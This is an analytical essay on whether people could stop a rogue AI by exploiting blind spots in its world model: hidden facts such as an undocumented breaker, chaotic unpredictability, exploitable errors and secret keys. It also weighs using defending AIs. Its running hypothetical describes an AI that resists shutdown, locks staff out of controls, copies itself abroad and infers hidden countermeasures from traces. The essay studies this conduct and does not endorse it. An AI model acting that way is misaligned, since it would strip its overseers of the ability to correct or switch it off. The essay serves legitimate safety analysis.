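# Blind spots in a highly capable AI's world model, and the use of one AI to counter another

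## The argument from what an AI cannot know

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Some argue that people trying to stop such a system would keep an advantage over it however capable it became, because no system can know everything in people's minds or foresee everything they do. Opponents answer that this kind of ignorance rarely decides a contest, and that other AI systems offer better protection. The dispute draws on philosophy, game theory and computer security. It centres on the system's world model, which is its representation of how the world is and how the world will respond to actions.

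A superhuman system beats the best people at a given task, as the leading chess and Go programs do. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Usage varies. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies "superhuman" to systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, while *The Problem* reserves "artificial superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by the laws of physics. This extreme definition suits their purpose because any limit on such a system would also apply to weaker ones.

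Suppose a rogue AI runs in a data centre and plans to stop its operators from switching it off. It has processed every manual, wiring diagram and maintenance log for the building, and it locks the staff out of the control software. But years earlier, a technician fitted a hand-operated breaker on the main supply cable and never wrote it down. The AI's plan fails because only she knows about the breaker, and she goes to the basement and pulls it.

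If the system has already copied itself to data centres in three other countries, pulling the breaker achieves almost nothing, even though the breaker is still secret. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, study scenarios closer to this one. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a system that has spread across the globe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

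### The four premises

A gap, or blind spot, is any fact, event or kind of situation that a system's world model leaves out or gets wrong. The argument that people could win through such gaps has four premises.

Premise 1: Every world model is incomplete.

Premise 2: Some of the gaps concern human minds, that is, what people know, intend or will do.

Premise 3: People can find such gaps, or create them.

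Premise 4: A gap that people have found or created can defeat the system's plan.

Conclusion: People could defeat a hostile AI, however capable, through what it has failed to model.

Premise 1 is close to trivial. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as a learned representation of aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and adds that it need not capture every aspect. A complete model is also impossible for a system inside the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole. Extra hardware does not help, because the hardware is part of the world too. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World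 Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point by treating the agent as a program running inside a larger computation. In that setting, the environment has more capacity than any agent within it.

A more informative result concerns where the gaps may lie. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action leads from one state of the environment to another. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several successive steps must contain such a model. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone an observer can then work out an estimate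 P̂ of each true probability P, with an error no greater than this:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent handles goals of 51 steps as well as any agent could, so that δ is zero, the error is at most 10 percentage points for a result that follows an action half the time. For a result that follows one time in a thousand, the bound is about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat that result as impossible and still be within the bound. The bound tightens as goals get longer and success more reliable, but Richens and colleagues note that there can always be some rare transitions that the agent did not have to learn. A very capable system's blind spots are therefore more likely to involve unusual situations than ordinary ones.

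The theorem assumes an agent that observes the full state of its environment, but a system that learns about a building mainly from its paperwork observes only part of that state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. Even so, the system has no evidence from which to learn about a breaker that has never affected anything it observes.

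Premise 2 follows almost immediately, since people are part of the world. For example, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that no system can predict precisely who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on the passing feelings and circumstances that make the difference. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast that a superintelligence would "perfectly understand human thinking and behavior". Taken literally, the forecast contradicts premise 2 and is very hard to defend. If it means only that such a system would understand people well enough to manipulate most of them, the system could still have many gaps in its understanding.

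Premise 3 is much harder to accept. The technician knows about the breaker, but she does not know that the system is unaware of it. A camera may have caught her fitting it, or the system may have noticed an old power cut that the official wiring diagram could not explain. People can only base a plan on a blind spot if they know where it is. The obvious way to find out is to test the system, but a test may reveal the blind spot to it. She could pull the breaker without knowing whether the system is aware of it, and she might get lucky, but a government could hardly rely on that.

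Premise 4 fails whenever the plan does not depend on the missing fact, for example when the system has copies abroad. Heylighen comes close to defending this premise when he argues that no agent could list everything that might obstruct its plans, since the list would include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every person alive now or in the future. The agent would then need a strategy against each obstacle and a check on how all the strategies interact. This is a good argument against a planner that tries to remove every possible obstacle, but people build many factories without trying to do that.

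Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possibilities, far too many for any computer to compare. Large language models still write useful answers of that length, because they generate text by predicting plausible continuations instead of comparing every possibility. A hostile planner could presumably narrow its options in the same way. Heylighen also argues that a language model's predictions of what is plausible carry human values, so the model would not turn hostile. This claim is about motive, so it doesn't help against a system that has already turned hostile.

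Other writers who stress the limits of prediction draw weaker conclusions from them. Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictable human behaviour might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, which would not by itself defeat it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that the limits are real but still concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* points out that a system unsure of its plan could often wait. So premises 1 and 2 can both be true of a system that people cannot beat.

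### Four kinds of gap

How useful a gap could be to people depends on what the system has missed. The breaker is a private fact, meaning something true that a person knows and the system has not observed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee bases his case on this kind of knowledge, which is held in brains and private databases (Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*). A private fact exists before the contest begins, so the system might still learn it in time.

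Events that nobody can predict are different, because people cannot foresee them any better than the AI can. A thunderstorm might cut the data centre's power three weeks after the system has settled its plan. Heninger and Johnson note that beyond about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. The storm may ruin the system's plan, but the staff cannot cause one when they need it, and it could as easily ruin their own plan.

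People can also make unpredictable choices on purpose. The staff might toss a coin each evening to decide whether to cut the power at midnight. The system can't foresee the result any better than it could foresee the storm, and this time people control when the surprise comes. The coin-tossing itself may be harder to hide. A system that learns of the policy can expect a power cut on about half the nights and prepare for one every night.

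The remaining kind is a systematic error, a mistake that the system makes repeatedly in one kind of situation, so that an opponent can provoke it. For example, the system might always dismiss a rising temperature as a faulty sensor. Staff who notice this can let the machine room overheat, and try again the next day if the first attempt fails. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes human-crafted strategies that beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting such errors. *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, from If Anyone Builds It, denies that a superintelligence must have such a flaw.

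With the breaker, the storm and the coin toss, the system lacks information, so it can fail even if it reasons faultlessly. With the overheating room, it has a correct temperature reading but draws the wrong conclusion, which is bad judgement. Greater intelligence can remedy bad judgement but not missing information, because more thought can draw out what is implicit in a system's observations but cannot supply an observation it never made. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are limits to how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. Heylighen likewise argues that however much a system works on itself, it won't understand much more about the world than its existing data allow.

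Bad judgement can often be corrected. A few records of real overheating, or an hour spent checking old alarms against the repair bills, might be enough to break the sensor habit. But some errors remain after any amount of thought, and Demski and Garrabrant work through an example.

An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If this statement has a proof, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The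 agent's logic can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

In this example, thinking longer causes the agent's mistake. The agent is a few lines of pseudocode that Demski and Garrabrant use to illustrate the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems fail this way. But it does show that we can't always assume a smarter system would notice its mistake.

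Observing today's systems also cannot settle what a superintelligence would miss. An exploitable flaw in a Go program proves that a system can be far better than people at one task and still make a mistake that people can provoke. But a superintelligence would presumably also be better than people at finding and fixing its own mistakes, perhaps including the one they were about to exploit. The mathematical results carry over more easily because the argument from size holds at any level of capability, but that argument guarantees only that gaps exist. Evidence that people can find a gap and use it to win has to come from systems that are, by definition, less capable than a superintelligence.

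### The rival claim

The main alternative to human surprise is a defending AI, an AI that people use to detect, resist or remove a hostile AI or its effects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that in a much-discussed AI takeover scenario, the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve. This objection leads easily to the claim that a defending AI is more reliable than human surprise.

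That claim is comparative, and much weaker than the claim that a defending AI would be sufficient. If surprise stopped one attack in a hundred and a defending AI stopped one in five, the defending AI would be twenty times as reliable, but four attacks in five would still succeed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that a sufficient defense, one that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state. The comparative claim could also be false. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of Buterin's essay, a critic notes that the best AIs in the takeover scenario are all allied with one another, so the systems that people asked for defensive technology could withhold it or supply poor versions.

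People can exploit a rogue AI's blind spots and also use another AI against it. The technician can tell a defending AI about her breaker, so that it can time the power cut to coincide with action against the copies abroad. But the rogue AI might then learn her secret from the defending AI.

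## Private knowledge and what can be inferred from traces

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument about knowledge that only one person has. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he opposed central planning because, he argued, nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge that a good plan needs. He allowed that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but practically everyone knows things about their own time and place that no expert knows. His examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open for the moment. Official statistics lose this sort of knowledge because statisticians lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. A society can therefore use such knowledge only by leaving the decision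 to the person who has it or getting that person to cooperate.

Some of this difficulty was specific to the ministries of 1945. An AI that could read every cargo manifest would not need to lump ships together, but it would still lack information that nobody had written in a manifest, such as a captain's willingness to take one more load for a friend.

Hayek also explained how the effects of private knowledge spread without anyone revealing it. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why. A hostile system could infer from the same price that tin had become scarcer, but not which source had disappeared. So people who act on what they know may give part of it away even if they tell nobody.

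In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, Lee uses Hayek's argument to dispute the idea that an AI could take over the world. Chess programs improve with computing power because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple. Most other work depends on knowledge, which computing power can't replace. An AI that knows all about French literature is no better at designing rockets. Armies and their suppliers know how to make weapons, and Lee thinks they are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI that wants to build a robot army. He expects there to be many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over.

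Lee argues about what a rogue system could not do, whereas the breaker is something the system would not expect. A system that can't make missiles may look for a plan that doesn't need them. Lee put a similar difficulty to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the takeover scenario. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that works even when some measurements are uncertain. Lee answered that inventing something is nearly all trial and error, which needs a lot of human help. That seems right for new weapons, but less so for a cyberattack, which a system could rehearse on copies of the target software.

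The brains and private databases in Lee's argument differ in how well they protect information. An intruder who gets past a database's security can copy its contents. Nobody can copy a brain, so a system can learn what a person knows only by questioning her or inferring it from what she has said and done.

### How much a few observations can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in the short story *That Alien Message*, suggests that a clever enough observer could infer a great deal. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, changing once per second. Each change is either bright or dim, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 changes. They notice that neighbouring groups resemble each other, guess that the message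 is a picture, and work out that it could show objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow, ten years apart, and physicists infer the laws of motion in the senders' world. Eventually people understand the senders well enough to deceive them.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

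The story can't be evidence that such inferences are possible, since its author decides what the physicists discover. But Yudkowsky also states two limits that hold for any observer. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and an observer can learn nothing about a quantity from data that have no correlation with it. He complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be close to what a clever human could manage.

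*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, puts the attraction between two apples half a metre apart at about ten billion times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze, far too weak for a webcam to detect. To measure the force between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, including a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out the wind. The first few frames of a video rule out many possible worlds, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The essay also includes a picture of an apple and one of grass for readers to study, both computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravity.

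A commenter replies that Newton's theory and general relativity both predict the fall of the apple, so a superintelligence might keep both in mind. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who claimed only that the system would have general relativity as a hypothesis. But thinking of a hypothesis is much easier than finding out whether it is true. The system in the data centre could easily consider that the building might have a breaker that the diagrams don't show. Without some trace of the breaker, it couldn't tell whether the breaker exists or where to look for it.

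### Secrets measured in bits

A random cryptographic key has no correlation with anything about its owner. Suppose that the technician protects a shutdown command with a key of 128 bits, and that a device picks each bit by the equivalent of a fair coin toss. The number of possible keys is

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

Even with data on her childhood, her politics and every song she likes, a system has to treat all these keys as equally likely, because none of those things influenced the device. At a trillion guesses per second, the system would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the right one.

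Suppose instead that she uses a line from a song and changes a few letters or adds a number. Assume there are roughly a million well-known lines and a thousand common ways to alter each. That makes a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits, and the same machine could try them all in a thousandth of a second. If the system also knows her favourite singer, and this cuts the million lines to a thousand, only a million possibilities remain, or about 20 bits. Trying them all would still take up to 270 years on a lock that accepts only ten attempts a day.

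The phrase is weak because she chose it herself, but a memorable phrase can be strong. Ten words picked by dice from a list of 7,776 words have about 129 bits of entropy, and a patient person can memorize them. No amount of intelligence could infer such a phrase, though the system might still learn it another way, for instance by watching her type it.

Most of what people know and decide is much less random than the key. How much someone's history and character narrow it down has to be measured.

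### Predicting one person

In an early large test, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, had 160 teams predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study. One of the outcomes was a child's average school grade at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each family the teams had 12,942 pieces of data from the years between birth and age nine, and they could train their models on 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. The score compares the squared errors of the predictions ŷ with the errors from giving every child the average grade of the training group, ȳ:

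$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best team scored 0.19 on grades, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best predictions for all six outcomes were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

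To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. They divide the expected error into two parts. Let Y be a child's grade, X the data about the child and f(X) the prediction:

$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

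The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation among children whose data are identical. The second term is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such children. These correspond to missing information and bad judgement, since a more intelligent predictor can reduce only the learning error.

A boy called Charles shows how irreducible error arises. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and for that one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His mother then stopped him working there, and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella did badly after her father died unexpectedly, years after the last data available to the teams. But error is irreducible only relative to the data. The firm that ran one of Charles's games, or a system with access to its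 records, could probably have seen that he was playing during lessons.

More recent projects have more data. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) used daily records of health, work and income for an entire country of more than six million people, and beat earlier models by a wide margin on outcomes such as early death. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports a model that predicts a person's next major life event and their age when it happens. It got both right in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the next-best deep-learning model. This is a large improvement over a few years ago, but the model still got at least one wrong in nearly two-thirds of cases.

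Another approach is to have a language model read about a person and then answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for the simulations. The survey column below gives the share of answers that each method matched, and the games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

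| Method of prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
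| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On survey answers, the simulation that used both sources closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Some of this came from inference, since the interviews stated the answer to only about one question in ten but gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So a small amount of data is enough to predict many opinions, as Yudkowsky would expect, and most of the rest adds little, as the physicist would expect.

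In the games, by contrast, none of the prompted simulations did better than assigning everybody the average choice, and hours of personal material didn't help. The specially trained model reached 0.24, but mainly by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Yet participants' choices in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.90, so the choices were not just noise. A planner who needs to know what people will do when something is at stake should probably give the games more weight than the survey.

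The survey results also look less impressive when the questions are new. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, simulations of particular people built from their answers to more than 500 questions. It compared the twins' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. Accuracy was measured as one minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, simulations given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged about 0.20, which corresponds to explaining about 4% of the variation between people.

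Park and colleagues checked whether their own simulations had the same fault. The ones built from demographic facts did, but the ones built from interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. So language models can distinguish between individuals, at least when they have rich, relevant material.

Much of the disagreement about how predictable people are comes from confusing averages with individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning a perfect set of simulated answers among people would leave the average unchanged, but the answers would no longer reveal anything about any one person. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average.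 Newer models and fuller personal data improved some results but did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns of the same problem with personality scores, where a model can keep its average error low by staying close to typical values.

A rogue AI could do a lot knowing only how people behave on average. To spread a false story, it would need to know only roughly what share of readers would believe it. To bribe a guard, it could try one guard after another, though any guard who refused might raise the alarm. But it couldn't tell from averages whether a particular technician will go down to the basement on a given night.

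Research using psychology experiments comes closer to predicting a single decision. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They then tested it on new participants, predicting each choice from that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. The trained model, also called Centaur, gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on average, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for the same language model without the extra training (converted from reported average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58).

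This is a clear advance, but at that rate Centaur still leaves about 0.63 bits of uncertainty per choice. Over 100 choices that adds up to about 63 bits, so the model would give the exact run a probability of about 1 in 10^19, though a planner would rarely need to predict an exact run. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether success of this kind shows that the model works like a human mind, but a hostile predictor would not need a model that does. A more practical limit is that Centaur had special training. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), work on a benchmark called Psych-201 found that telling an ordinary chat model whom to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals.

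The best evidence for the other side concerns people who leave long public records. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model to play the chief financial officer of a named public company at a given date, and compared its optimism with that officer's own survey answers from 2002 to 2025. The model's score significantly predicted the officer's answer, and predictions improved when the model received more information. For optimism about the officer's own firm, adding the officer's previous answer did not improve the prediction, although the model sometimes already had that answer. Financial officers' views of their companies depend heavily on published results, so much of what the model predicted was hardly private. A technician who has never given an interview would presumably be harder to predict.

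These results set a minimum for what a predictor can do. A superintelligence might infer more from the same interview, and a system that watched someone for years would have much more information than an interview provides. This would not help either system infer the 128-bit key, but it might help a good deal in identifying who is likely to have one.

### A plan in one head

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) presents an extreme case of private knowledge. Aliens are on their way to conquer the Earth, and their spying devices can observe everything there except human thoughts. The United Nations therefore appoints four people, called Wallfacers, to devise secret defence plans. They may command enormous resources without explaining their orders, and may lie to anyone. The aliens' human allies then assign people called Wallbreakers to work out the Wallfacers' plans.

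Wallbreakers uncover three of the four plans. One Wallfacer asks for giant hydrogen bombs and a base on Mercury, and his Wallbreaker infers what he wants them for. Another turns out to be married to his Wallbreaker. The fourth, Luo Ji, does almost nothing for years. He then joins a project whose accepted purpose is to spread clouds of dust in space that would reveal approaching alien ships. He arranges the bombs that release the dust so that the clouds could also make the sun flicker in a code, giving away the location of the aliens' home to anyone who might want to destroy it. He then tells the aliens what he has done, because the threat can deter them only if they know about it.

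A novel proves nothing about what real observers could infer, but Liu's plot is sound on one point. An action reveals a secret only to the extent that it is likelier if the secret exists. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{secret} \mid \text{trace})}{P(\text{no secret} \mid \text{trace})} = \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P(\text{no secret})} \times \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{secret})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{no secret})}$$

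Suppose the system in the data centre starts by giving a hidden breaker a probability of 1 in 10,000. It then finds an old invoice for a heavy switch that appears on no diagram. If such an invoice is 20 times likelier when there is a hidden breaker, the probability rises to about 1 in 500. A record of the technician entering the basement on a Sunday, if it is equally strong evidence, raises it to about 1 in 26. A short power cut on the same Sunday, again equally strong, raises it to 44%, provided that each trace counts as separate evidence. Any one of the three alone would have raised it only to about 1 in 500. If the technician had instead fitted the breaker during scheduled maintenance, when people buy switches and cut the power anyway, each trace would have been about as likely without a hidden breaker, and the system would have learned almost nothing. Luo Ji's dust clouds work in the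 same way.

Sharing the secret is riskier than acting on it alone. If each person who knows about the breaker has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep the secret is about 60% for ten people and about 21% for thirty. The system might also read any message they send each other. But she can't deal with the copies in three other countries by herself, so she needs other people's help whether or not she tells them why.

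Hayek's firms saved tin without knowing why, and in principle people could act against a rogue AI without knowing why either. Someone could order engineers in all four countries to cut the power at three in the morning for a safety drill. The engineers couldn't give away the plan because they wouldn't know it. But the system might see the order, and it would surely notice that the drill covered exactly the four buildings where it was running.

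## Events that no predictor can foresee

The system in the data centre could in principle find out about the breaker, because the technician already knows about it. Nobody yet knows whether a thunderstorm will cut the building's power in three weeks, so the system could not learn that by spying on people. In 1814 the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson reply that a mind with very slightly imperfect information could still fail to predict a great deal, because many systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially, so two situations too similar to tell apart by measurement may soon turn out differently.

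### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, shows how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm.

Let *b* be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of the disk ahead, and let *db* be the player's uncertainty about *b*. If the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, then *b* = *R* sin θ, so the uncertainty about the angle is *dθ* = *db* / (*R* cos θ). The bounce changes the ball's direction by 2θ, which doubles that uncertainty. The ball then travels at least the distance *L* to the next disk, and the possible paths spread apart on the way. Since cos θ is never more than 1,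 the new uncertainty is at least five times the old one:

$$db_1 \ge 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L\,db_0}{R\cos\theta} \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0$$

The same thing happens at every bounce, so after *N* bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of at least 5^*N*. Suppose that it starts at 10^-10 m, about the diameter of an atom. After 12 bounces it is

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10}\ \text{m} \approx 2.4\ \text{cm}$$

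This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one possible path hits the middle of the next disk, another misses it altogether. The player can't remove this uncertainty by measuring the ball's position more precisely, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position makes the velocity less certain.

Better instruments help surprisingly little. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty reaches 2 cm after about three bounces. The number of extra bounces that a camera a thousand times better would provide is

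$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 5} \approx 4.3$$

Another thousandfold improvement would make the camera precise to the size of an atom and add about four more. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, because the rules are simple geometry that the player already knows.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill, and that there are tasks that nobody could ever do very well. They accept that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. In harder cases, even the averages drift unpredictably.

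Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and whether a whole brain magnifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions is an open question. They say only that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. Even if they are right, a chaotic brain can still produce very predictable behaviour. For example, almost everyone leaves a burning building.

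### Prediction and control

Heninger's description of professional pinball suggests that players can plan a strategy that works consistently even if they cannot predict the ball, although he argues that they can't. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. They keep it away from the chaotic parts of the board, so they don't need to know where it would be after 12 bounces. Heninger sees this as a sign of the ceiling, because chaos confines good players to part of the board. But players care about their score, and his calculation doesn't set a limit on that.

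People also live in a chaotic world. They can't forecast a storm a month ahead, but they have built cities where storms are common. If chaos prevented every planner from becoming powerful, it would have prevented people from becoming powerful. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence in particular, someone would have to argue that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. That is hard to defend, since it implies that human science and technology have little further to go.

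Chaos magnifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. If somebody moves the pinball sideways by the width of an atom, its position 12 bounces later changes by more than 2 cm. A player who knew the path exactly could therefore choose between very different outcomes with a push too small to see. But choosing the right push takes the same atomic precision as predicting the ball. A system that can't foresee a storm three weeks ahead also can't reliably cause one with a small push.

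Repeatedly correcting the ball's path requires much less knowledge than predicting it far ahead. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. For a nearly head-on hit, the uncertainty grows to about half a millimetre before the ball reaches the next disk, and then the machine measures again. In principle it could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, although it could never predict where an undisturbed ball would be after 12 bounces. Some unstable systems can be stabilised without any measurement. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

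Chaos hinders a rogue AI more the longer it has to act without new information. While it can watch the staff and respond within seconds, it may need to predict their actions only seconds ahead. If they cut its cameras and network connections, it has to rely on older forecasts, which become less accurate with each hour. People who hope to benefit from unpredictability would probably do better to block the AI's access to new information than to wait for an unpredictable event such as a storm.

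### Whether anyone can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger claim than Heninger and Johnson. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. The brain is a complex system, and in their view nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. They accept that partial models are possible, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare these to a weather forecast, which reproduces only some of the weather's behaviour.

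According to Simon (2023), chaos is one of seven features that together make a system fully complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Two others are a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down and a constantly changing boundary between the system and its surroundings. Simon says their master argument is that artificial general intelligence would require an adequate model of such systems, either those in the brain or those around it, and that no adequate model is possible.

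Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average across many individuals. They borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round:

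$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a player who wins half the time shrinks by about 5% a round:

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

After 100 rounds, the average over a vast number of players would be about 131 times the original stake, while the typical player would have about 0.5% of it left.

This gamble is easy to model even though it is non-ergodic, because anyone who knows the two multipliers can calculate both results. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example is too simple. They argue that minds and societies are harder to model because they lack the recurring patterns that a model needs. Machine learning adjusts a program to fit past examples. The usual guarantee that the program will also do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if the world has changed in the meantime.

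That is correct, but a program can work without a guarantee, as people do in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a human brain can respond adequately to a new situation without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But as materialists, they also accept that the brain is a physical system. It evidently manages without a complete model of its surroundings, so it is unclear why a machine would need one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, which leaves open what might be possible with future mathematics.

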